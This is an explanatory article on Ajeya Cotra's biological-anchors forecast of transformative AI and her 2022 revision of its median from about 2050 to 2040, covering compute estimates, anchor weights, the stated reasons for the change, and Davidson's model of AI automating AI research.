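# Ajeya Cotra's 2022 revision of her median date for transformative AI, from about 2050 to about 2040

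## What did the 2020 report forecast, and how did it reach 2050?

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on reducing risks from AI among other causes, posted a draft report estimating when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. TAI here means AI with an effect on the world as large as that of the industrial revolution. She put the chance of TAI by about 2050 at 50%, making that her median date. In August 2022 she moved her median date to about 2040.

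The 2050 figure came from an explicit calculation whose inputs anyone could change. Cotra (2022) wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that she did the main work on the report between May 2019, three months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2, and July 2020, a month after GPT-3. The report ran to more than 200 pages with its appendices and stayed a draft. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called the specific numbers "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the key graphics widely, since the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

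Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, could use the forecast to decide what to fund. In an interview about the draft, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), she said the most important threshold was whether TAI had a decent chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky had written in 2016 that the chance by 2036 was at least 10%. If that estimate held up, Open Philanthropy would put more money into AI risk and could make specific bets about which institutions and kinds of system would matter. If the plausible range had started 40 years out, Open Philanthropy would have leaned towards slower investments, such as work with high-school students.

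### The definition

Cotra defined TAI as software that would make world output double about every two and a half years, instead of about every 25 as it does now. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* restates her definition as growth of roughly 20–30% a year, about ten times the present rate. She told Filan that she deliberately left open what the software would look like, so that nobody had to settle whether it was one program or many, or whether it had feelings. This made the definition vague, and she needed something more concrete for the calculation.

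Cotra pictured a single trained model, general enough that many copies of it, deployed across the economy, would produce the jump in growth. She thought a "virtual human" that did remote work as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a person would be enough, though the actual model might be weaker than a person in some respects and far stronger in others. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) described two routes by which a model trained in 2020 could have doubled the economy by about 2024. It could automate a wide range of jobs almost at once, or it could work as an automated scientist, speeding up research on some other transformative technology by much more than ten times, so that the technology arrived within a couple of years and then raised growth.

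### How much computation would training take?

Earlier writers, including Ray Kurzweil, had forecast human-level AI by asking when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap. Their dates mostly fell between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan that they had estimated the cost of the wrong thing, because someone who owns a computer that could run a brain-like program still has to search for the program. In current AI, that search is training, which takes far more computation than running the trained program once. She set out to estimate how much computation training would take, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers.

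She started from an estimate by another colleague, Joe Carlsmith, of what hardware could run the brain's "software" at human speed. On his central estimate, each synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, fires about once a second and does the equivalent of one to ten FLOP each time, which comes to around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the whole brain. There are about a thousand times fewer nerve cells than synapses, so the processes inside each cell would have to require a thousand times more computation than a synapse to change the total.

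Cotra then estimated how much computation a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need compared with the brain. It might need less, because it could get by with somewhat less than the full range of human abilities. But things people design tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. For example, a camera resolves less than an eye and costs more to make. On balance, she settled on ten times the brain's computation, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a reader), so running a model faster doesn't change its FLOP per subjective second.

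For the three anchors that carried most of her weight, the rest follows from a formula:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the computation per subjective second just described. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network. Networks of the time did a fairly stable amount of computation per parameter, and Cotra used that ratio to estimate that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The term K × P^α is the number of data points the model must learn from. She estimated the exponent α at about 0.8 from trends in existing networks, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data.

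H is the effective horizon length, her largest source of uncertainty. It measures how much subjective time a model must process to get one useful data point, meaning one signal about whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. A model learning to predict the next word gets this signal at every word, while one learning to manage a research programme might wait months for it.

Cotra applied the formula to a small case, a model that picks up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. Learning a game takes a person hours, so H is about an hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. She guessed that the model would need to be larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with about 3 × 10⁹ parameters and running on 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700, it would need about 6 × 10¹⁰ games' worth of experience, and training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At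 the 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar she used, that would cost $200 million, and she was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on it.

### Seconds or years

Cotra's argument for horizons of months or years was based on learning speed. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet it was still much less useful than a person for nearly every language-based job. A model that had to take on new work throughout the economy would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as humans do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a learning algorithm by hand. She expected them to get it by meta-learning, which means training a model on many learning problems so that it becomes good at learning. Evolution did something similar with animals, whose generations last months or years. If it takes about a generation to tell which of two brains learns better, H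 might be about that long.

She listed many ways around this. Human raters can reward a step now because they expect it to help later, as parents do with homework. Long chains of reasoning break into short steps that a model can learn separately. Skills may also carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes in games that lasted about 20, but it played well because its fast tactics made up for its mediocre strategy.

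Nobody knew how these effects would average out. In one of Cotra's toy models, a fixed share of the training data went to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same share of what remained went to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon was 4.4 years with a share of 20% and 15 minutes with a share of 80%. Cotra wrote that she had started out sympathetic to the view that long-horizon training would dominate but had ended up very uncertain. She also noted that differing intuitions on this point seemed to cause much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

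### The anchors and their weights

Cotra divided the range of horizons into three and gave each part its own hypothesis. She added three more hypotheses based on other biological quantities. These six hypotheses are the "biological anchors" of the title.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
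| Neural network, short horizon | Horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes; horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Horizon of 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Horizon of 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
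| All of these too low | None | None | 10% |

The first and last estimates in the table don't use the formula. A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by roughly a thousand, partly because existing systems needed far more experience than people do. For example, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, had trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. For evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any moment, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's doing about 10,000 FLOP per second, and multiplied their combined computation per second by 10¹⁶ seconds.

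The genome anchor assumes a model that matches the brain's computation but has only 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in human DNA. The reasoning is that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design anything so compact. She found the idea more useful as a guess at how much of a network's training would need long horizons.

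She also reduced the probability of low compute requirements, because if TAI needed no more than AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP, which had cost about $1 million, some company would surely have built it already. She gave requirements that low a probability of about zero and made smaller reductions as the requirement rose to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor and 10% in the short-horizon one, and it raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to the 10²⁸ in the table.

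Cotra set the weights by judgment. She treated the long-horizon anchor as a naive, cautious default and estimated an 80% chance that it or something requiring less computation would work. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because the shortcuts described above seemed likely to shorten a horizon of months by a factor of a few hundred, but less likely to shorten it by the factor of a few hundred thousand that the short horizon needs. She gave 10% to "all too low", the chance that even evolution's computation would not be enough. She thought someone could defend 25% for that possibility, but not 50%.

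### When could someone afford it?

The rest of the model compares the computation needed for a TAI training run, which falls as methods improve, with the computation that the richest AI project can buy, which rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 visual guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, sets out the three assumptions behind these projections.

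Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that matching a 2012 image classifier took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, which proved too slow. She gave two reasons, quoted in a reader's comment under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on the benchmarks in the study, but nobody can work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative model that does not yet exist. Such a model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She also capped the total gain at between two and five orders of magnitude (factors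 of ten).

Epoch AI reports that Cotra assumed the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that the gains would level off after six orders of magnitude. Her starting value for 2025 was 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

She estimated that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, and assumed that this spending would double every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. She based the ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She started the projection in 2025 because she expected spending to catch up rapidly before then and grow more slowly afterward.

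With these inputs, one can calculate by hand the year that the medium-horizon anchor implies. The formula's central values are 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, a horizon of 8.8 hours and about 6 × 10¹⁴ data points, which multiply to roughly 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's stated median, from a simulation that draws the inputs from probability distributions, is lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and the table below uses that figure. In the table, the requirement halves every two years from 2020 until it has fallen a thousandfold, as Cotra assumed for this anchor. The American economy starts at $21 trillion in 2020 and grows at her rate of 3% a year.

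| Year | Largest training budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP affordable | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |
| 2030 | $6 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10³² |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 × 10³² |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2044 | $430 billion (at the ceiling) | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

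The curves cross in 2044. The same calculation can be done in effective compute, which Open Philanthropy defines in a later model of AI progress as software multiplied by physical compute. By 2044, better algorithms make each FLOP as useful as a thousand were in 2020, so 3.3 × 10³¹ physical FLOP equal 3.3 × 10³⁴ effective FLOP, just over the original requirement.

This calculation is rough because it treats each ceiling as a sudden stop, and a gradual levelling-off would push the date later. Once budgets reach their ceiling and algorithmic gains run out, affordable computation grows only about 36% a year, so a starting requirement of 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 3 × 10³⁴ delays the crossing by six years, to 2050.

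Applying the same arithmetic to the other medians, with Cotra's separate settings for each, gives about 2028 for the lifetime anchor, 2036 for the short horizon, 2043 for the genome, 2063 for the long horizon and 2078 for evolution. The three anchors that require the least compute together have 35% of the weight, and the medium horizon brings the total to 65%, so the halfway point falls among the medium-horizon cases. In the full model each anchor covers a wide range of values, and the combined estimate of training compute spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

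### Affordable is not the same as built

The model estimates the probability that, by a given year, some project could pay for the training run. Cotra used that as a stand-in for the arrival of TAI, and told Filan how the two could differ. TAI could come earlier if a collection of specialised models, perhaps with some conventional programming, transformed the economy before any single model could. It could come later if the money and chips were available but the data or training environments were not. She thought this uncertainty considerable, though smaller than the uncertainty inside the model. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method, but defended it more modestly as a way to set bounds on when TAI might arrive.

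According to Epoch AI, the model put the probability of TAI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The 2100 figure could not have exceeded 90%, because Cotra assumed there would be no TAI this century if all six anchors were too low. She suspected that the model's probabilities were too high for the early years, when regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could get in the way, and too low for the later ones, by which time researchers would probably have found routes to TAI that do not depend on scaling up 2020 methods.

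In 2022, Cotra summarized the report's forecast as a roughly 15% probability of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. These figures were close to her all-things-considered view when she wrote the report, since other ways of approaching the question had not moved her far from them. Some accounts give the median as 2052, the year in which the model's curve crosses 50%. Cotra rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than the estimate had. Others give 2053, which is probably another reading of the same curve. A difference of a year or two is insignificant when the compute needed for training is uncertain by 22 orders of magnitude.

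## What exactly changed in August 2022?

In August 2022, two years after finishing most of the work on the draft report, Cotra published new probabilities for TAI: about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

| Probability of TAI | Year reached, 2020 view | Year reached, 2022 view | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 | 6 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 | 6 |
| 35% | about 2044 (interpolated) | 2036 | about 8 |
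| 50% | 2050 | 2040 | 10 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 | 14 |

Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and her probability of it by 2050 from 50% to 60%.

These probabilities are Cotra's personal judgment after taking everything into account. She did not rerun the model. Her 2020 judgment had stayed close to the model's output partly by choice. For dates 10 to 50 years away, she could not tell whether the model would give too much probability or too little, so she used its output as a rough estimate. Hadshar quotes the draft report on this in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a 2022 forecasting tournament.

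Epoch AI listed the 2022 forecast among those based on judgment, but also described it as derived from the same model. Both descriptions are partly right. Several of Cotra's reasons amount to changes in the model's inputs, such as the effective horizon length or the price of computation. But she gave no new weights for the anchors, so readers can't recompute the 2040 median from her inputs as they can the 2050 one.

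Cotra called the post a catalogue of "fairly gradual changes" in her thinking. No single event had prompted it, but it seemed to her a good time to take stock, and a couple of people had asked for her current view. She expected the numbers to be "pretty volatile" and said she wouldn't be surprised if they moved significantly again. Even in 2020, she wrote, she would have given meaningfully different answers on different days.

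### How big a change was it?

When Cotra wrote in August 2022, the old median of 2050 was 28 years away, and the new one of 2040 was 18 years away. The wait for a 10% chance of transformative AI shrank more in proportion, from ten years to four. The forecast for the early years also mattered most for Open Philanthropy's grants, and a 35% chance by 2036 is well past the threshold that Cotra had described to Filan.

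In practice, the revision changed little about Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI risk than it could, because it lacked the staff time to find and evaluate grants. Cotra wrote that in theory the revision should move money towards AI risk and away from areas such as biological risk. She thought the biggest effect on her own behaviour would be that she'd feel less sheepish about urgency when she tried to recruit people.

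A median doesn't show the probability of earlier dates. Stein-Perlman (2022) shared the post on another forum under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, and a reader asked him to add the 15% chance by 2030 to the title so that nobody would think they were "ok until 2040". He had already cut the word "median" to make the title fit on one line.

Cotra's new median of 2040 was early but not extreme compared with other forecasts of the time. Epoch AI collected several, which used different definitions of advanced AI. The median was 2039 among users of the forecasting site Metaculus in October 2022, 2043 for Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, and 2059 among the 738 machine-learning researchers who answered a 2022 survey.

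The tournament that Hadshar analysed included 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on shorter-range questions. Their median date for an AI system that could pass four set tests, including a two-hour Turing test, was 2060. Hadshar also replaced some of the inputs to Cotra's model with their forecasts, but kept Cotra's estimate of how much computation training would take. This gave a median of about 2080.

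In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2070. Cotra's threshold for TAI is higher, at growth of 20–30%, yet she gave it a 60% chance by 2050. Hadshar found the forecasters' answers inconsistent with one another, so the 3.8% may not be a considered view, but the gap is far too wide for inconsistency alone to explain.

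### A likelihood ratio of three

Cotra expressed the change for 2036 as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. A probability of 15% is odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, and 35% is odds of 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. Dividing the new odds by the old gives the ratio:

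**(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 3.05**

Cotra was claiming that what she had observed and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely in a world that gets transformative AI by 2036 as in one that does not.

To see how this produces 35%, take 100 possible futures, of which 15 have TAI by 2036 and 85 do not. Suppose that someone in Cotra's position would have made the same observations and reached the same conclusions in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. That leaves 9 futures with TAI by 2036 and 17 without, and 9 out of 26 is about 35%. Any two percentages in a three-to-one ratio would give the same result.

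A ratio of three is a moderate update. Someone who started at 1% and accepted it would move only to about 3%. Readers also had no reason to adopt it in full. Epoch AI pointed out that how far the post should move a reader depends on how much the reader already trusted the model and whether they had already accounted for the same evidence.

Besides ordinary evidence, the ratio also includes what Cotra called "logical updates from thinking more", which are conclusions she could have reached in 2020 if she had thought about the question for longer. It therefore does not measure how much AI progress had surprised her.

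For TAI by 2050, the odds rose from 1 to 1.5, a ratio of only 1.5. In 2020 Cotra put 15% of her probability before 2036, 35% between 2036 and 2050, and 50% on later dates or never. In 2022 the shares were 35%, 25% and 40%. The first share more than doubled but, oddly, the middle share fell to 71% of its 2020 value while the last fell only to 80%. On these numbers, what she had learned counted slightly more against TAI in the 2040s than against TAI in the 2060s. Rounding could explain this, because a figure of 62% for TAI by 2050 instead of 60% would remove the difference.

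### The shape of the curve

Cotra wrote that her forecast had become more concentrated as well as earlier. In her 2020 forecast, the probability of transformative AI rose from 10% to 60% over about 32 years, from 2032 to 2064. In her 2022 forecast, the same rise took about 24 years, from 2026 to 2050. A 50% interval usually runs from the 25% mark to the 75% mark, but she chose a lower range to focus on the early dates, which she considered more important and easier to think about.

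She expected the probability to rise very slowly beyond 60%. If TAI had not arrived by then, most of the models behind her forecast would probably be wrong, and she would fall back on simple priors. Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to her stated probabilities and extended it, which gave 90% by 2077 and 97% by 2100. Those are not her numbers, and they fit badly with the slow rise she described. Epoch AI warned that its extrapolations would misrepresent forecasters' beliefs in some important ways.

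Readers of the post soon tested the part of the curve she had specified, working out how much probability it put on each year. The last column in the table below shows the chance of TAI arriving in a given year if it has not arrived before then.

| Period | Probability added | Average per year | Yearly chance if TAI has not arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | 10 points | 2.5 points | 2.6% |
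| 2026–2030 | 5 points | 1.25 points | 1.4% |
| 2030–2036 | 20 points | 3.3 points | 4.4% |
| 2036–2040 | 15 points | 3.75 points | 6.3% |
| 2040–2050 | 10 points | 1 point | 2.2% |

One complaint was that the forecast dips in the late 2020s. It makes TAI half as likely in 2028 as in 2024, then nearly three times as likely in 2032 as in 2028, and it is hard to see why. A reader who called this "really weird" suggested moving the 10% mark to 2027 or 2028. Another, who had plotted the curve, suggested lowering the 2026 figure to 5%. With that change, the average probability per year rises steadily until 2040, from 1.25 percentage points to 2.5, 3.3 and then 3.75.

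Someone else argued that an early bump could make sense if growth in computation was likely to hit a limit before 2026, but that would not explain why the curve speeds up again after 2030. Cotra did not defend the dip. She replied that 10% by 2026 now looked a bit too high to her and that she was tempted to move the date to 2027 or 2028, though this intuition could change from day to day. The 10% by 2026 is therefore the weakest of her published numbers. Moving the date to 2028 would also narrow the span from 10% to 60% further, to 22 years.

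The other complaint was that the probability Cotra assigned to each year falls too sharply after 2040, from almost 4 percentage points to 1. Some fall is inevitable because less probability remains for later years, but the last column of the table shows that the yearly chance drops by about two-thirds even after allowing for that. If TAI had not arrived by 2040, Cotra's numbers would give it only a 20% chance of arriving in the following decade. One reader, whose own median was somewhat earlier than hers, thought that chance should be much higher.

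Cotra defended this part of the curve. She replied that spending on large training runs was rising fast, which was easy because it had started low. TAI might well arrive during that boom. If it didn't, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training by some point in the 2040s or 2050s, and they could not keep raising budgets at the same rate. Inputs would then grow more slowly, so each further year would add less probability. She added that she was not sure exactly how this worked out.

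The reader agreed that growth in spending must slow at some point, but replied that a drop as sharp as hers requires confidence that it will slow around 2040. Someone unsure of the date would spread the slowdown over many years and get a gentler curve. This seems right, especially as Cotra's own reply allowed for the slowdown to come at any point in a two-decade range. Her 2020 numbers had much the same kink, implying 2.5 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2050 and then 0.7 a year until 2064. In the 2020 model, the kink came from budgets reaching their ceiling in the 2040s and algorithmic gains running out. In 2022 it came ten years earlier. Faster growth in spending would make budgets reach the ceiling sooner, but she did not calculate how much sooner.

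Neither complaint affects the median. Smoothing the curve would mostly move probability among the years before 2030 and add some to the 2040s, and the probability of transformative AI by 2040 could stay at 50%.

### Her reasons, in order

Cotra listed seven reasons for the earlier dates, "roughly in order of importance":

1. AI that automates most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough to count as transformative, a lower bar than automating nearly all remote work.
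2. Such a system may not need expensive meta-learning, so training with short horizons looked more plausible.
3. She now gave significant weight to a "GPT-N" anchor, the hypothesis that TAI needs about as much computation as a language model scaled up to roughly brain size.
4. Progress in chips and algorithms depends on how much people invest in it, and AI could attract more investment and do some of the research itself.
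5. Deep learning had kept improving with scale and had not hit a wall.
6. AI had improved faster on some benchmarks than forecasters had predicted.
7. Computation in 2020 had been nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed.

She also gave reasons for later dates, but considered those reasons much weaker. New research on scaling suggested that a model of a given size needs more training data than she had assumed, and companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products.

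In Cotra's own ranking, the top four reasons for the revision are three changes in how she thought transformative AI might be built and one change in how she modelled research. Observed progress comes fifth and sixth, although people often attribute the revision to AI systems' progress in coding and reasoning.

The ranking is rough, and she did not say how many years each reason accounted for. The last one may belong higher. In the hand calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, that correction alone makes computation nearly ten times cheaper from the start and moves the curves' crossing from 2044 to about 2040.

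The top three reasons depend on one another, so their effects can't simply be added together. Cotra thought meta-learning might be unnecessary because the first transformative system might only have to do AI research, and she gave the GPT-N anchor more weight because that lower bar had already made short horizons more likely. Much of the revision therefore depends on whether automating AI research would be enough to make a system transformative.

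## Why did she decide that automating AI research would be enough?

In 2020 Cotra pictured a transformative model as one that could do nearly all remote work, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, if it made AI progress many times faster. She credited this change to discussions with the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, among others.

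Cotra had earlier pictured AI automating science, which would give the world a vast number of extra scientists and make technology of every kind advance explosively. In her later picture, AI automates AI research first. This quickly leads to much better AI, which then automates science and everything else. She wrote that this would "make the world crazy almost as quickly".

In an example she called an oversimplification, Cotra supposed that the field would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist. If researchers had AI systems that could develop AI and made the field progress ten times as fast, the same work would take one year. The example assumes they have those systems from the first day. If the systems arrived after six years instead, the last four years of work would take about five months, and the total wait would fall only to about six and a half years. The time saved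 depends on how much sooner AI can learn to develop AI than to do science in general.

Cotra expected AI research to be automated a good deal sooner than all other fields. Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so the model could be smaller. She also thought that AI development suited short-horizon training better than most work does, which lowers H in her training formula. Model size has a more than proportional effect in that formula, because a smaller network needs both less computation per subjective second and less data. A model with a tenth of the parameters takes about 63 times less computation to train (10 × 10^0.8). In the hand calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, that alone would move the crossing from 2044 to late 2037. Cotra didn't say how much smaller the model could be, so this example only shows how sensitive the date is to that judgment.

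### A new belief or a lower finishing line?

A forecaster may move a date earlier because she expects faster progress or because she is now forecasting an easier event. Cotra headed this reason "Picturing a more specific and somewhat lower bar for TAI", which sounds like the second. A system that can only do AI research could not run a business or cure a disease. If such a system counts as TAI, the median moves earlier even without new evidence about how fast AI is improving.

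Cotra kept the same definition of TAI but changed her view of the weakest system that could meet it, and her new view could be false. One reader of the post doubted it, arguing that automated researchers could search through small changes to network designs and training methods, but that this might yield only the easy gains. Getting from there to automated science, the reader argued, might take a new learning algorithm that no such search would find.

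The "new belief" reading fits her work better. Her 2020 report already counted an automated scientist as transformative, so it never required the first system to do all the work itself. The 2022 version adds a step before the science, in which automated AI research has to produce the AI that will do it. That step takes time and might fail. In her example it takes a year, which is short compared with the ten-year revision. If it took five or ten years, much of the revision would come from forecasting an earlier event rather than from a new belief.

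The idea that automating AI research would be enough for transformative AI was decades old when Cotra added it to her forecast. In 1965, the early computer scientist I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Cotra could have reached this belief in 2020, so it is one of her "logical updates" rather than a reaction to surprising progress in AI.

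### How Davidson modelled the feedback

For her fourth reason, Cotra applies the same loop to the years before AI can do most AI research. In 2020 she had extended past trends in algorithms, chip prices and spending, and she admitted in 2022 that she had not put much thought into those forecasts. But progress in chips and algorithms depends on how much money and labour go into it. If early AI products made money, investment would rise above its old trend. If early systems also did some of the research, total research effort could grow faster than companies could hire people.

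She credited Shulman with raising the point and her colleague Tom Davidson with the research behind it. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) replaced her trend lines with a simulation that tracks the effective compute in the largest training run.

At each step, the simulation uses effective compute to calculate the share of the economy's cognitive tasks that AI could perform. In Davidson's best-guess run, 10³² effective FLOP is enough for 20% of these tasks, weighted by economic value, and 10³⁶ is enough for all of them. AI then takes over a growing share of the work in chip design and software research, which speeds up both. It also raises GDP, which enlarges training budgets. The next training run is therefore bigger and produces AI that can do more of the work.

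Davidson also assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. After that, the labour and capital going into hardware research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, and the labour going into software research by 25% instead of 20%. He estimated from historical data that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, but only 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.

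The boost from automation starts small and grows. If AI does a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − x). AI may also do far more of its own tasks than people ever did. How much that helps depends on whether plenty of work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. Davidson's best guess puts the upper limit at a total of 1/(1 − x)³:

**1/(1 − x) ≤ gain in output ≤ 1/(1 − x)³**

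Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight. His estimates for AI research were near the bottom of this range. In his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by about 1.8. He expected AI research to be easier to automate than most work, because there is plenty of code to learn from, the work involves few physical objects, and researchers face few regulatory barriers to using AI themselves.

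These modest factors compound. In the best-guess run, getting from AI that could automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them took about five years with automation, compared with about 12 with human investment alone. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), compared this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. When a reader asked Cotra whether the ability to automate AI development would appear suddenly, she similarly replied that coding models already helped a little and would take over increasingly complex parts of the work, perhaps rapidly but without a sudden leap.

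Davidson then ran the simulation many times with the 2020 report's range of training requirements. The median date was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's model. In a later essay, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander attributes the whole shift to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. But in Davidson's best-guess run, which moves the date from 2050 to 2044, help from weaker AI systems brings it forward by about six years and faster growth in spending by about two, while other changes push it back. His date is also for AI that could automate essentially all cognitive work, a higher bar than TAI, so comparing dates for the same milestone would show a larger shift.

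Davidson's median and Cotra's both moved by ten years, but that is a coincidence. Davidson kept a demanding endpoint, and his ten-year shift came from what happens before that point, whereas Cotra also changed which system she was waiting for. One of his results does support her argument. Full automation of a given difficulty comes sooner if useful AI arrives long before it, because the useful AI has more time to help. Shortening the stretch from 20% to 100% automation by two years delayed the endpoint by three.

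By 2026, Alexander thought that even 2043 looked late and that self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect. If he was right about self-improvement, it cannot explain why AI had already progressed faster than Cotra forecast in 2020.

### Does computation limit research more than labour?

Another reader of Cotra's post objected that AI research was held back by computation, not labour. Even if people were taken out of the work entirely, the reader wrote, "the computers still only go as far as they go". The reader argued that even small experiments can run short of computation, and that work at the frontier needs enormous amounts. The recent results that had most surprised forecasters, in this reader's view, came from combining massive computation with fairly simple, mostly familiar techniques.

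The podcast host Rob Wiblin made the same case in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* in July 2026. If Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, automated its entire staff, it would still need chips to run experiments and train models. Its research team had already grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. Wiblin also cited a researcher's remark that some work that took a year during a doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon. That is a 365-fold gain, yet progress over the decade had stayed roughly constant. The comparison exaggerates the gain because it measures speed at old tasks, not at whatever slows researchers down today. Wiblin conceded that better code libraries are not the same as automated staff.

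Chips are scarce. Wiblin reported that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026 and that the industry was spending perhaps $600 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Investment has therefore responded to success much as Cotra expected. But the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by 50% since December, although better chips were on the market and the world's supply of AI computation was tripling every year. Some of the extra money was going into higher prices, which weakens the loop.

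Davidson had allowed for the objection. In his simulation, software research needs computation for experiments as well as labour, and he listed this as something that could slow progress even after full automation. How much it slows depends on how well labour can substitute for computation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a simple rule from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, and gave the two inputs equal weight:

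**research output = √(labour × computation)**

With computation fixed, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the output. If this rule is applied to her 2022 example, AI that multiplied labour by ten would turn ten years of work into about three, not one. Under the rule, a shortage of chips shrinks the gain from extra labour but never caps it, because researchers can always think harder about fewer experiments. If instead every new idea needs a fixed amount of testing, extra labour soon adds nothing. Wiblin thought the outcome depended on whether AI would have superhuman research insight and could quickly find big savings in computation. In July 2026 he considered both questions open.

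### What has happened inside the AI companies

Anthropic's figures, which Wiblin reviewed, showed each employee shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier, with Claude writing 80% of it. This is weaker evidence of faster research than it seems. An analysis by Thomas Kwa, and the discussion under it, gave a limit on how much code output could grow. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, that more code requires proportionally more of this other work, and that they write only code they need. Then even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase means either that the other work limits researchers less strictly or that much of the new code adds little.

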